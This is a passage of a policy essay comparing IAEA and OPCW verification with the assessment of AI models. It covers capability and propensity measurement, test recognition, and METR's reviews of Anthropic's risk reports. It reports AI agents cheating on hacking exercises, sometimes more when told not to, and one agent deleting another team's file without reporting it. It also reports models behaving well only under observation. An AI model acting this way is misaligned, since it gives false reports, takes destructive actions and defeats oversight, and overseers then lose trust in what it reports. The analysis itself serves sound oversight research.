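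More frequent stocktakes would help, because the plant handles about 154 kg in a week, and 3.29 times a 1% error on that amount is about 5 kg. But Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman point out in *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* (2014) that a full stocktake at a large plant takes about a week. Operators therefore have to estimate some of the material while it is inside the equipment, which brings back part of the error. Inspectors also rely on seals and cameras, though these cannot cover every pipe and tank.

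The published error can also be too optimistic. At a Japanese plant making plutonium fuel, the amount of plutonium unaccounted for had grown to about 69 kg by 1994. The operator believed it was powder stuck inside the equipment, but measurements of that residue were uncertain by about 15%, so the IAEA could not rule out that enough for a bomb was missing. Lyman reports that the operator resisted cutting open its sealed work chambers until an advocacy group revealed the discrepancy. The operator then spent $100 million on cleaning and replacing equipment, and announced in November 1996 that less than 10 kg remained unexplained.

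At Thorp, a British reprocessing plant, a broken pipe leaked solution containing an estimated 190 kg of plutonium, and nobody noticed for about eight months. No safety instrument had alerted the operator. The first sign of trouble came in 2005, when the accounting staff found an unusual difference between the material sent to the plant and the material measured there.

These cases show that inspectors do not always know where all the plutonium is. Accountancy is still useful, because the Japanese operator and the inspectors were disagreeing about a specific quantity, in kilograms, and could largely resolve the disagreement by taking the equipment apart. But that quantity covers only declared material. Baker (2023) notes in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that the IAEA's older system, which concentrated on declared facilities, repeatedly failed to detect secret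 ones.

### Copies leave no gap

A language model consists mostly of its weights, the numbers that its developer sets during training. Someone who steals a model by copying its weights leaves the original file in place. The developer's closing stock therefore still matches its opening stock, and the accountancy equation gives zero however dangerous the model is.

Critics of an "IAEA for AI" have made several versions of this objection. Afina and Lewis (2023) make the most sweeping one in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*. They point out that nuclear weapons require special materials with measurable signatures, so inspectors can discover secret work from tiny traces. AI is mostly software with many uses, and they argue that it is "difficult, if not impossible, to contain" because it is intangible, especially as developers release more models openly. They conclude that IAEA-style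 verification would not work for AI.

Stewart (2023), in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*, puts more weight on the danger itself, arguing that the ways AI could cause a catastrophe are less clear than they are for nuclear weapons. According to Digital Watch's *Should IAEA inspire AI governance?*, Stewart also argues that something intangible is hard to safeguard in the way inspectors safeguard nuclear material.

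AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues on economic grounds that export controls on nuclear material work because a few suppliers can keep others from getting it, and that AI has no input that is equally easy to withhold. The article adds that having even one crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, whereas the strategic value of AI rises gradually with performance.

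Afina and Lewis are right about containment. Once a developer has published a model's weights, no inspector can establish how many copies exist or retrieve them. But an assessor reporting on a particular model doesn't need to find every copy, only to confirm that the model it tested is the one the company is using. This is easy to check with a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file that changes if even one number in the file changes. An assessor with access to both files could compare their hashes and identify the model more exactly than any laboratory can weigh plutonium.

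But an assessor could not tell from the hash what the model can do. New tools or instructions might also change the model's behaviour considerably without changing its weights. Intangibility is therefore a serious obstacle to tracking models, but an assessor with access to one faces the harder problem of finding something relevant to measure.

### Counting chips instead

Baker's answer is to count the hardware. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, which states could declare and inspectors could examine. Under a hypothetical scheme Baker describes, inspectors would look for chips diverted to undeclared sites and check for tampering with the built-in mechanisms that verify how the chips are used.

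Baker reviewed how nuclear arms control handled similar problems and found that the strongest system of each type had no known major failures. States also accepted intrusive checks, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where they kept their nuclear weapons. He roughly estimates that inspecting data centres would cost about as much as checking nuclear material, or less. His optimism depends on engineers first developing ways to check chips without exposing trade secrets, and on governments starting with a limited system that they can expand.

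Computing power is probably the best reply to the claim that there is nothing to count in AI. AI Frontiers accepts that computing power is the closest equivalent to plutonium, and that a handful of companies dominate the production of advanced chips. But it objects that people have smuggled many of these chips into China, that these companies' dominance will not last, and that better algorithms can make up for weaker hardware.

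Evidence from Anthropic strengthens the last objection. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that were ahead of every other public model, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Outside estimates had typically been too high. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms, though he still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

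California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Regulators chose a large number to catch the most capable models, but some of those models may now fall below it. Skilled designers need less plutonium for a weapon than unskilled ones, but the amount has a physical minimum and does not shrink with every improvement in software, as the computation needed to train a capable model can.

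Chip counts could support useful findings, for example that no undeclared training run above a certain size took place in a country, but they could not show whether a model was dangerous. In one of Baker's examples, a treaty rule would stop training once a model's skill at cyberattacks reached a set level on "some objective benchmark". Inspectors could use chip records to establish that training had stopped, but someone would first have to measure the model's skill.

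### The search for a unit of capability

Capability scores depend heavily on how testers run the test. One important choice is how much computation they let a model use before stopping it. In a 2026 study, *More compute, more capability*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) let frontier models use much more computation, which affected their scores, how hard a task they could solve and how quickly the field seemed to be advancing. Better prompts and tools can have similar effects.

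A low score may therefore mean that the testers didn't try hard enough. Scores can also be too high. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) ran 22 frontier models on 23 hacking exercises for the security company Dreadnode and examined the record of each run. Under the standard instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the time on average, but this fell to 26.1% after he removed the passes in which a model had cheated, for example by finding a published solution online. Some models' original scores were up to five times their scores without those passes.

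Inspectors have a numerical estimate of the expected measurement error at a reprocessing plant, but testers usually have no good estimate of how much too high or too low an AI capability score might be.

In November 2026, OpenAI's leaders proposed a measure that looks more like a physical quantity. Developers first train a language model to predict the next fragment of text, a stage called pretraining. Perplexity measures how well the model does this on text it has not seen, and lower is better. A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely fragments. Pretraining loss is the logarithm of perplexity.

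In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) argued that developers should compare this number and use it in shared safety standards. Companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and each would cross a limit only after its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached an agreed milestone. The measure is attractive because it is a single number that doesn't depend on clever prompting. It can also be taken before the developer trains the model to act as an assistant, so the model has less opportunity to tailor its behaviour to testers.

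Kaplan welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own loss curve in reply, but listed three drawbacks. Loss doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward it for good results. Companies can also change their loss figures without changing how capable their models are. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) explains that they could do this by changing how they arrange training or format the test text. And a limit on loss alone would encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous.

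His figures for four OpenAI models clearly show the first drawback. The last column is Anthropic's internal index of overall capability, where higher is better.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four models, meaning it predicts text best, but only the third-highest index score. GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, yet their scores differ by more than 15 points. An inspector who looked only at loss would have ranked GPT-4.5 as most in need of attention.

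The companies do not yet measure loss on a common scale. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) points out that each company uses its own private code for the measurement, so a reader can compare the slopes of two companies' curves but not their heights. It is as if each country weighed its plutonium with its own version of the kilogram. An outside body could fix this by testing every model on one text that it keeps secret, but the test would still miss the gains from reinforcement learning.

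Kaplan would combine several measures, including overall capability, how well models can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. That seems more sensible than relying on loss alone, because these measures are closer to what people fear. But the closer a measure is to the danger, the more it depends on the testers' judgement.

There is also no agreed level of capability that counts as dangerous. Governments could choose one by convention, as the IAEA did with 8 kg of plutonium, but the IAEA was setting a threshold on a scale that already existed. An AI body would also have to agree on the scale, and keep revising the tests behind it as models became able to pass them.

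### Propensity as a failure rate

Propensity looks easier to quantify, since testers can run a model many times and count how often it misbehaves. If they see no failures in n independent trials, they can say with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below roughly 3/n. A model that fails with probability p in each trial has a (1 − p)^n chance of getting through all n without a failure. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

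After 3,000 trials without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.1%. A model that carries out ten million tasks a day could still fail up to 10,000 times a day. To show with the same confidence that it fails less than once in a million tasks, testers would need three million trials without a failure. For rare but catastrophic behaviour, the number of trials needed soon becomes impractical.

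Like the detection limit for plutonium, this limit comes with a stated confidence level and gets tighter with more work. The difference is that the 3/n rule holds only if the trials are a fair sample of the situations in which people will use the model.

Suppose the 3,000 trials were all short tasks, but 2% of real work consists of long projects with little supervision, in which the model misbehaves 10% of the time. Its overall failure rate is then at least 0.2%, twice the upper limit the testers calculated. Their arithmetic was correct, but running more short tasks would have made them more confident in a wrong answer.

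Test recognition, which Bengio and colleagues found to be increasingly common, can weaken the limit even more. If a model recognises a share r of the trials as tests and always behaves well in those, only the remaining trials carry information, and the limit becomes 3/((1 − r)n). With r at 90%, only 300 of 3,000 clean trials carry information, and the limit rises from 0.1% to 1%. If the model recognises every test, there is no limit. Testers would also have to know r, which is difficult because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Even if r is known, the formula is optimistic because it assumes that the model recognises all kinds of test equally often, whereas scenarios that offer an obvious chance to misbehave may be the easiest to recognise.

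The direction of the resulting error is also uncertain. A model might behave better in response to signs that it is being watched, or worse in response to signs that nothing real is at stake.

Kouremetis's experiment shows how much a test's instructions can affect its results. He ran the same exercises with the standard instructions, with an added request not to cheat, and with a stern version that listed forbidden methods and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Across the 22 models, the cheating rate fell from 33.0% with the standard instructions to 8.5% with the stern version, although four models cheated more when told not to. The warning may simply have made the rules clearer, so the drop does not prove that the models recognised a test. But an assessor still has no obvious way to decide which of the two rates is the models' propensity to cheat.

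Nuclear operators also know when inspectors are coming, which is a fair point in favour of the comparison. The IAEA's list of ways to hide a diversion includes borrowing material from another site for the duration of an inspection and replacing real fuel assemblies with dummies. But inspectors can detect both by physical means. A simultaneous visit to the other site can reveal that the borrowed plutonium is missing, and a dummy assembly gives off the wrong radiation. A model that behaves well only during tests leaves no comparable physical evidence.

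The nearest substitute is to examine what models do in real use, because the sample then comes from the behaviour being assessed. This would be a considerable improvement on testing alone, but assessors would need the developer's logs and a reliable way to find bad behaviour in them.

### What the 2026 cheating figures measure

In early December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, one of the most ambitious attempts to compare models' propensities. It includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The company runs each of 20 models through 25 scenarios and averages the rates. In one scenario, the user asks an agent to free up space in a shared file store. One agent did so by deleting a large file that another team was still using, and didn't report the deletion, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal,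 2026).

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate, at 0.8% of runs. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% and the related Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Faisal reports the highest rate, 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance. A company choosing an agent to work on its files would have good reason to prefer a model with a low rate.

The 0.8% rate is much harder to interpret outside the test. The average gives every scenario equal weight, but nobody knows how often each kind of situation comes up at work. Gray Swan could replace five scenarios with harder ones and get a different rate from the same model. Repeated runs also add less information than independent trials would, because a model that passes a scenario once will probably pass it again. If each scenario counted as a single trial, even a perfect record on all 25 would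 only show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate was below about 11%.

Gray Swan reasonably keeps its test items private so that they don't end up in training data. But this prevents a second team from repeating the measurement independently, which it could do with a sample of plutonium.

Testers must also decide what counts as cheating and find it in long records of the agents' actions. In its own study, AISI used another AI model to search such records, and it describes its cheating rates as lower-bound estimates because that model may miss cases. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had people confirm each successful instance of cheating that it reported, but still warns readers to treat its figures as detections by its current tool rather than "an absolute claim about the behavior of any model".

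These choices can produce very different figures. Kouremetis recounts that NIST found cheating in 0.3% of the records from Cybench, a well-known set of hacking exercises, while another audit found it in 3.4% of successful runs. In his own experiment, 37.1% of passes involved cheating under the standard instructions. The three audits covered different models and counted differently, so the figures don't contradict one another, but each would give a reader who saw only that figure a very different impression of how common cheating is.

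Testers can measure propensity in relative terms. They can establish that one model cheats more than another on the same tasks, or that a new version is worse than the last. But they have no way to convert the result into a rate for real use with a known margin of error, as a plant operator can convert instrument readings into kilograms.

### Weapons defined by purpose

Chemical inspectors already work with a less clear-cut measure than a plutonium balance. Chlorine disinfects drinking water, but armies have also used it to kill people. Banning every chemical that could serve as a weapon would shut down much of industry, while a fixed list would encourage states to invent chemicals that were not on it.

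The Chemical Weapons Convention solves this with the general purpose criterion. It treats every toxic chemical as a weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or protection against chemical attack, and its type and quantity are consistent with that purpose. The same riot control grenade can therefore be legal for police to use and illegal on a battlefield.

The condition about quantities lets inspectors check claims about intention. A laboratory that says it is testing gas masks has a plausible reason to keep a few grams of nerve agent but not several tonnes. For the most dangerous listed chemicals, the convention also limits each state to one tonne in total for all permitted purposes. Inspectors thus combine a definition based on purpose with lists and amounts they can check on site.

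This is a better precedent for AI than plutonium is, at least for misuse. A model that finds flaws in software is useful both to the people who repair them and to criminals, and its capability score can't be used to distinguish these uses. An assessor could instead check whether the pattern of use fits the stated purpose. A customer that scans its own systems for flaws resembles the gas-mask laboratory, while one that scans thousands of other companies' systems gives more reason for suspicion. The assessor would examine customer records and usage logs, much as OPCW inspectors may examine a plant's production and sales. Openly released models would escape this check because their developers can't see who runs them.

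The criterion doesn't help assessors measure propensity. In the chemical case, the intentions are those of people, who leave traces that inspectors can find when they order equipment and fill shells. Nobody intended Gray Swan's agent to delete another team's file. Even if the developer's records proved that its purpose was legitimate, an assessor who had read them all would still not know how often the agent would do it again.

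## From evidence to a published verdict

After collecting evidence, inspectors must decide what they can justifiably tell the public. The IAEA made most of that decision in advance. For nearly every state, its staff choose from a short list of standard conclusions, each with fixed conditions.

### The IAEA's standard conclusions

IAEA staff complete the usual inspections and review, and must also consider whether the agency would judge anything they found to be a safeguards concern. The type of safeguards agreement a state has then limits how favourable the conclusion can be. The table lists the conditions, with the IAEA's counts of states for 2024.

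| Agreement with the state | Inspectors must have found no indication of | Conclusion | States |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comprehensive agreement and Additional Protocol, evaluation complete | Diversion of declared material; undeclared production or processing at declared sites; undeclared material or activities anywhere else | All nuclear material remained in peaceful activities | 75 |
| Comprehensive agreement and Additional Protocol, evaluation continuing | Diversion of declared material; undeclared production or processing at declared sites | Declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities | 61 |
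| Comprehensive agreement without an Additional Protocol | Diversion of declared material; undeclared production or processing at declared sites | Declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities | 31 |
| Comprehensive agreement with an old-style small quantities protocol | – | None | 15 |
| Agreement on particular items (India, Israel, Pakistan) | Diversion of the material, or misuse of the facilities and items covered | The items covered remained in peaceful activities | 3 |
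| Voluntary offer by one of the five nuclear powers | Undeclared withdrawal of material from safeguards | Material in selected facilities stayed in peaceful use or left safeguards as the agreement permits | 5 |
| No agreement in force | – | None | 3 |

In the Safeguards Statement for 2025, the broader conclusion again covers 75 states, and another 63 have an Additional Protocol but an unfinished evaluation.

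The two most common conclusions differ by a single word, "declared". For 92 states in 2024, the agency vouched only for declared material, which leaves out what a secret programme would use. It either lacked the access that an Additional Protocol gives or had not finished checking, so the narrower conclusion does not imply that those states had such a programme. Checking can take years. Morocco's protocol took effect in 2011, and the agency first reached the broader conclusion about Morocco for 2024.

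The IAEA drew no conclusion about the 15 states with old-style small quantities protocols. These protocols date from 1974 and spare states with little or no nuclear material most of the usual reporting and inspection. In 2005 the IAEA's Board decided that the original text was a weakness in the system and approved a stricter one. The agency kept drawing conclusions about states with the old text for years, then stopped, explaining that its means of checking them were too limited and that they had had plenty of time to switch. In 2024 four states adopted the newer text and two gave up their protocols. The agency had withdrawn a favourable finding because it no longer trusted its own method, without any new evidence against the states. An AI assessor could likewise withdraw a favourable finding if it lost confidence in the test behind it.

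All the favourable conclusions depend on the phrase "no indication", which means inspectors looked for signs of a breach and found none. The strength of this evidence depends on how likely they were to find a breach if there was one. Suppose one state in 20 has a secret programme. If inspectors would detect one only 20% of the time, a search that finds nothing lowers the probability that a state has a programme from 5% to about 4%. If they would detect one 90% of the time, the probability falls to about 0.5%. The published phrase would be the same in both cases.

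The IAEA does not publish a detection rate for secret programmes, and it probably could not calculate one, since nobody knows how many it has missed. Instead, it reserves its strongest conclusion for states where it has the legal right to inspect thoroughly.

### Iraq's correct but incomplete accounts

The broader conclusion exists because of Iraq, which belonged to the NPT and had a comprehensive safeguards agreement. Before the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq's main nuclear centre at Tuwaitha and could account for the nuclear fuel Iraq had declared. After the war, the UN Security Council gave inspectors sweeping rights of access. They discovered that Iraq had spent years trying to enrich uranium for weapons, mainly with large electromagnets, and had built undeclared plants to do it. Some of the secret research had taken place at Tuwaitha, in buildings the inspectors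 did not visit.

The secret uranium was never recorded in the accounts, so more accurate scales would not have helped. The agency needed to judge whether a state's declaration was complete as well as correct, and the Additional Protocol gave it more ways to do so. Its staff now compare each state's declaration with trade records, scientific publications, environmental samples and sometimes intelligence from other governments. They also use satellite images, and the agency acquired more than 2,800 of these from commercial suppliers in 2025, according to Xinhua.

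From all this, the IAEA has to judge that something does not exist anywhere in a country. Two competent teams could read the same file and disagree, which makes the task much more like assessing an AI model than balancing a plutonium account. Critics who reject the comparison because AI has nothing to weigh tend to overlook that the IAEA's most valued finding is this kind of judgment, not a weight.

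Physics makes the IAEA's judgement easier, though. A nuclear weapon needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and there are only a few ways to get either. Staff can list the routes open to a country and look for signs of each, such as imports of special steel or traces of uranium on a wall. Most routes need large buildings and many workers.

AI developers also list ways their models could cause a catastrophe, but no physical law limits the possible routes. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) therefore has to argue separately that its list is sufficient. An assessor could check every route on the list and still miss an unlisted one that leads to catastrophe.

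### Inspection goals or an overall judgement

Safeguards experts have disagreed about how much the IAEA should rely on judgement. In the 1990s it worked mainly to inspection goals that it set for each type of facility. Inspectors had to be able to detect the loss of one significant quantity within a fixed time, such as one month for separated plutonium or three months for plutonium in spent fuel. The agency could then report how many facilities had met the goals.

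Olli Heinonen, who ran the IAEA's safeguards department from 2005 to 2010, argued in 2017 that the published statement had become less tied to those measured goals. Readers outside the agency could see if the share of facilities that met their goals fell from one year to the next and ask why, but they cannot tell how well inspections went that year if they are told only that a state's material remained in peaceful activities.

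The agency defends judging each state as a whole partly as a way to decide where to send inspectors. If it set identical goals for identical facilities, most inspectors would go to countries with large civil nuclear industries, such as Japan, Germany and Canada, whether or not anyone had reason to worry about them. By considering everything it knows about a state, the agency can concentrate on the routes a bomb-maker there would most likely take. Russia and some other governments objected that this would let officials treat states differently for political reasons. The agency replied that it would rely on objective technical factors.

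Iraq's history supports the agency's position on the main point, because a count of goals met at Iraq's declared facilities would have revealed nothing about the secret ones. But Heinonen's criticism still holds, since the agency could judge a state as a whole and also publish how far it had met its measured goals. The more an inspecting body relies on judgement, the more its readers need some figure to check that judgement against. An AI assessor would start where Heinonen thought the IAEA was heading, with an overall judgement and few measured goals to support it.

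### Syria's declaration

The OPCW had to judge whether Syria's declaration of its chemical weapons was complete, and it withheld a favourable finding for more than a decade. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents and ingredients. By January 2016, contractors and several governments had destroyed everything Syria had declared, under the OPCW's supervision.

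The OPCW still doubted the declaration, and in 2014 it formed a team to go through the gaps and inconsistencies with the Syrian government. Over the following decade the team raised 26 issues and closed only seven. In April 2017, more than a year after the declared stock had gone, sarin killed dozens of people in the town of Khan Shaykhun, and a joint investigation by the UN and the OPCW held the Syrian government responsible. The OPCW kept reporting that it could not consider the declaration accurate and complete.

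It could reach this verdict without knowing what Syria was hiding. It only had to identify specific questions that Syria's account left open and show that the answers so far did not resolve them.

Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, and its successor gave inspectors access. In May 2026 an OPCW team found undeclared chemical munitions, including rockets of the type used at Ghouta, related materials and extensive documents, according to Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). The OPCW disclosed the find in a monthly update on 26 May, according to Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria* (2026). In July the OPCW restored Syria's voting rights, according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026). By September it had confirmed that the Syrian authorities had destroyed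 at least 42 aerial bombs, the first such effort since 2014, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026).

The inspectors also have far more documents to work with. Syria told the Security Council in June that it had facilitated 32 visits and handed over more than 60,000 pages. By October it had submitted around 100,000 documents, according to a Syrian state news agency report, *Syria submits 100,000 documents on deposed regime's chemical program* (Jeles, 2026). In November the same agency reported the OPCW Director-General's praise for Syria's cooperation in *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026).

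The find showed that the OPCW had been right not to accept Syria's declaration, although inspectors located the weapons only after a new government helped them. At the Security Council, Russia's delegate still questioned how quickly the OPCW seemed to be assigning blame, and complained that the organisation had "long ago compromised itself". France warned that the find was only beginning to reveal how much Syria had hidden.

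An evaluator reading an AI developer's risk report is in much the same position as the OPCW in 2014. The evaluator may be able to show that the report has gaps, but not what explains them.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR published a verdict of roughly this kind on 20 October 2026. In its 186-page August report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model pursuing ends its developer did not intend) was low for the models it had in July. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

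METR's reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". They had less access than Anthropic later described in an announcement about independent evaluators. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but it redacted nothing. METR made minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments before publication but changed none of its conclusions.

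The argument under review consists of graded claims. Anthropic considers it very unlikely, for example, that its models have severe misalignment that nobody has noticed and that affects their behaviour across the board. It gives four supporting reasons:

- experience with its earlier models
- experience with training processes that people had deliberately designed to be adversarial
- the particular training that these models received
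- its alignment assessment of the models

It rates hidden misalignment as only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" on each of these four grounds, so the overall claim is stronger than any of the individual ratings.

Several weak reasons can justify a strong conclusion, but only if they don't all fail together. Suppose an assessor starts from even odds of hidden misalignment, and passing each of four independent checks cuts those odds by a factor of four. Passing all four cuts them by a factor of 256, which leaves a probability of about 0.4%. But if a misaligned model has a one-in-ten chance of passing all four for the same reason, perhaps because it behaves well whenever it might be under observation, the probability is about 9%. More checks with the same weakness would barely reduce it.

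Anthropic acknowledges some of this danger. Its list of limitations includes the possibility that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. The list also includes a review of the risk assessment by Claude, Anthropic's own model, which is hardly an independent check. The IAEA's sources are less likely to fail together, because scrubbing uranium traces from a building does not hide a government's imports or change how the building looks in satellite images.

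METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low. It based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. Jurkovic and colleagues judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

This doubt about detection is probably the most serious part of the verdict. If the methods would rarely expose a dangerous model, not finding one is weak evidence that none exists, just as an inspection that finds nothing is weak evidence if the inspectors would miss four out of five secret programmes. METR's reassurance also relies on the models' limited capability, so it could stop holding as models improve, even if their alignment stayed the same.

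Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public report led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, a finding no outsider could have reached. There can be good reasons to withhold such examples, since describing what a monitoring system missed might help someone evade it. But a careful reader of the public report would have thought too highly of the monitoring. When the IAEA leaves Finland's plutonium out of its public statement, readers learn less about Finland, but the omission doesn't make the conclusion look better supported than it is.

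### Agreeing with a conclusion but not with the case for it

METR has repeatedly distinguished whether a developer's conclusion is true from whether the developer's evidence establishes it. In March 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). Its main disagreement was over how likely the alignment assessment was to detect a problem if one existed.

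The split was sharper in May, when METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe from automating research and development. Part of the evidence was a survey on how people used the model. METR criticised the survey's small sample and question wording, and found that Anthropic's summary had counted one missing response as negative. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field.

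Greater access did not make the verdict simpler. For a later assessment, Anthropic gave METR a private version of the August report and extensive other unpublished data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk was low, but thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), adds that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. Researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to interpret it.

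In its annual statement, the IAEA draws a conclusion only if its staff can meet the conditions for it. If they can't, it doesn't publish a best guess, whatever they privately believe. On Iran, for example, its Director General warned that the IAEA would "not be in a position to provide assurance" of a purely peaceful programme until Iran helped resolve the outstanding questions. He did not say how likely he thought a secret weapons effort was.

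METR's practice is more informative, because readers learn both what the evaluators believe and how well the developer has supported it. It is also easier to misuse, since a company could quote the evaluators' agreement and leave out the rest. Under a rule like the IAEA's, the October review would probably have ended without a conclusion, because the evaluators doubted that the methods could detect what they were meant to detect. A policymaker who needed to act that month might well prefer the best guess, but the IAEA's rule is safer for a body that has to treat every developer alike, year after year.

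### What standard verdicts for AI would require

It may not be possible to write a fixed set of verdicts for AI. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies is premature. Companies do not make standard claims about risk that an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control. Good scores on alignment tests may only mean that training taught the model to game them. She argues that people cannot develop safety standards if they have to rely on opaque judgement, so the evidence about risk should be public.

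This directly challenges the inspectors' model, in which the evidence stays secret. The IAEA does make its methods public. Anyone can read its template agreement, its definition of a significant quantity and the conditions for each conclusion, all of which scientists and governments argued over for decades. But this only partly answers the challenge, because AI evaluators are still developing their methods and need real results to find out which ones work.

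Cotra's objection is much stronger against some verdicts than others. The table sketches five verdicts that an assessor might use. It follows the IAEA's principle that the assessor sets the conditions for each verdict before seeing the evidence.

| Possible verdict | What the assessor would need | Feasible in late 2026? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No conclusion | A published list of required evidence and a record of what is missing | Yes |
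| The developer's account is not complete | Specific questions that the developer has failed to answer | Yes, with access to an unredacted report |
| No indication that the tested model has a named capability above a set level | The model without its safeguards; enough time, tools and computation to bring out its best performance; a check for cheating; proof that the company uses the same model | For some capabilities |
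| No indication of serious misbehaviour in recorded use | Logs that fairly represent real use, including use inside the company; a measured detection rate for the monitoring | Only with far more access than is usual |
| No indication of severe hidden misalignment | Methods known to expose a misaligned model even when it recognises tests | No |

An assessor could issue a "no conclusion" verdict without any advance in AI science. This verdict would also make developers easier to compare, since each would have to meet the same list of requirements. The verdict that an account is incomplete follows the OPCW's practice in Syria. METR's criticisms of Anthropic already resemble a list of open issues, and an assessor could number these criticisms and report each year which ones the developer had resolved.

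The capability verdict would have suited METR's October finding best, because METR based that finding mainly on the models' limited capabilities. But METR reached it by reading a report, and to issue the verdict in the table it would have to run or closely supervise the tests. Even then, the familiar measurement problems would limit how much readers could conclude from "no indication".

For recorded use, an AI assessor could measure its own chance of detecting misbehaviour, which the IAEA can't easily do for secret nuclear programmes. It could plant known examples of misbehaviour in a developer's logs and count how many the monitoring caught. If the monitoring caught 45 out of 50, readers would at least have a detection rate to help them interpret "no indication". That rate would probably be too high, because examples that people write may be easier to spot than misbehaviour that a capable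 model tries to conceal. Anthropic's report already includes evaluations of its automated monitoring, so the main change would be to let an outsider choose the examples and publish the result.

No assessor could honestly issue the verdict on hidden misalignment yet. It is the AI equivalent of the broader conclusion, and probably the verdict governments most want. Listing it would still be useful, because readers would see that no developer had received it and would not mistake a favourable capability verdict for a finding that a system is safe overall.

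METR has so far standardised a statement about redactions, which is more modest than a verdict on risk. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over the same four weeks, opens with a statement that the companies redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions except where the text notes otherwise. METR can write this with confidence because it knows what it saw and what the companies removed, but it would need much more to make a statement about the risk itself.

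Fixed verdicts would have drawbacks too. Developers would try to meet the stated conditions, and if those were badly chosen, a developer could meet all of them and still have a dangerous model. The IAEA had a comparable problem with Iraq and responded by adding a more demanding conclusion. It later stopped drawing conclusions from old-style small quantities protocols. A body assessing AI would have to revise its conditions far more often, and a developer that had just earned a favourable verdict would have good reason to object.

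## Who answers for the evidence: states and private firms

The OPCW raised its doubts about Syria's chemical weapons with the Syrian government, which had signed the Chemical Weapons Convention and written the declaration of its weapons. Anthropic, a private company, had signed no treaty and was free to ignore the doubts METR raised about its risk report.

Chemical inspectors regularly visit private firms, which AI assessors would also have to deal with. At the end of 2017, 4,851 chemical plants and laboratories were open to routine OPCW inspection, and inspectors visited 241 of them in 48 countries that year, according to the OPCW's *Summary of Verification Activities in 2017* (2018). Unlike in AI assessment, a chemical company's government acts as an intermediary between the company and the inspectors, and answers for what the company declares.

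### From a British plant to The Hague

Suppose a British company makes 50 tonnes a year of an organic compound that contains phosphorus. The compound is not on any of the convention's three lists of controlled chemicals, known as schedules. But most nerve agents contain phosphorus, so a plant that makes such compounds can be inspected once it makes 30 tonnes a year, instead of the usual 200.

The Chemical Weapons Act 1996 obliges companies, universities and individuals who work with the chemicals concerned to give the government the information it asks for and to let OPCW inspectors in. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026) describes the reporting process. Companies enter their figures in a secure online database run by the UK National Authority, an office within the department that collects information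 from about 350 organisations a year. The authority combines the figures into a national declaration, which must reach the OPCW within 90 days of the end of the year. It sent the declaration for 2024 on 18 March 2025.

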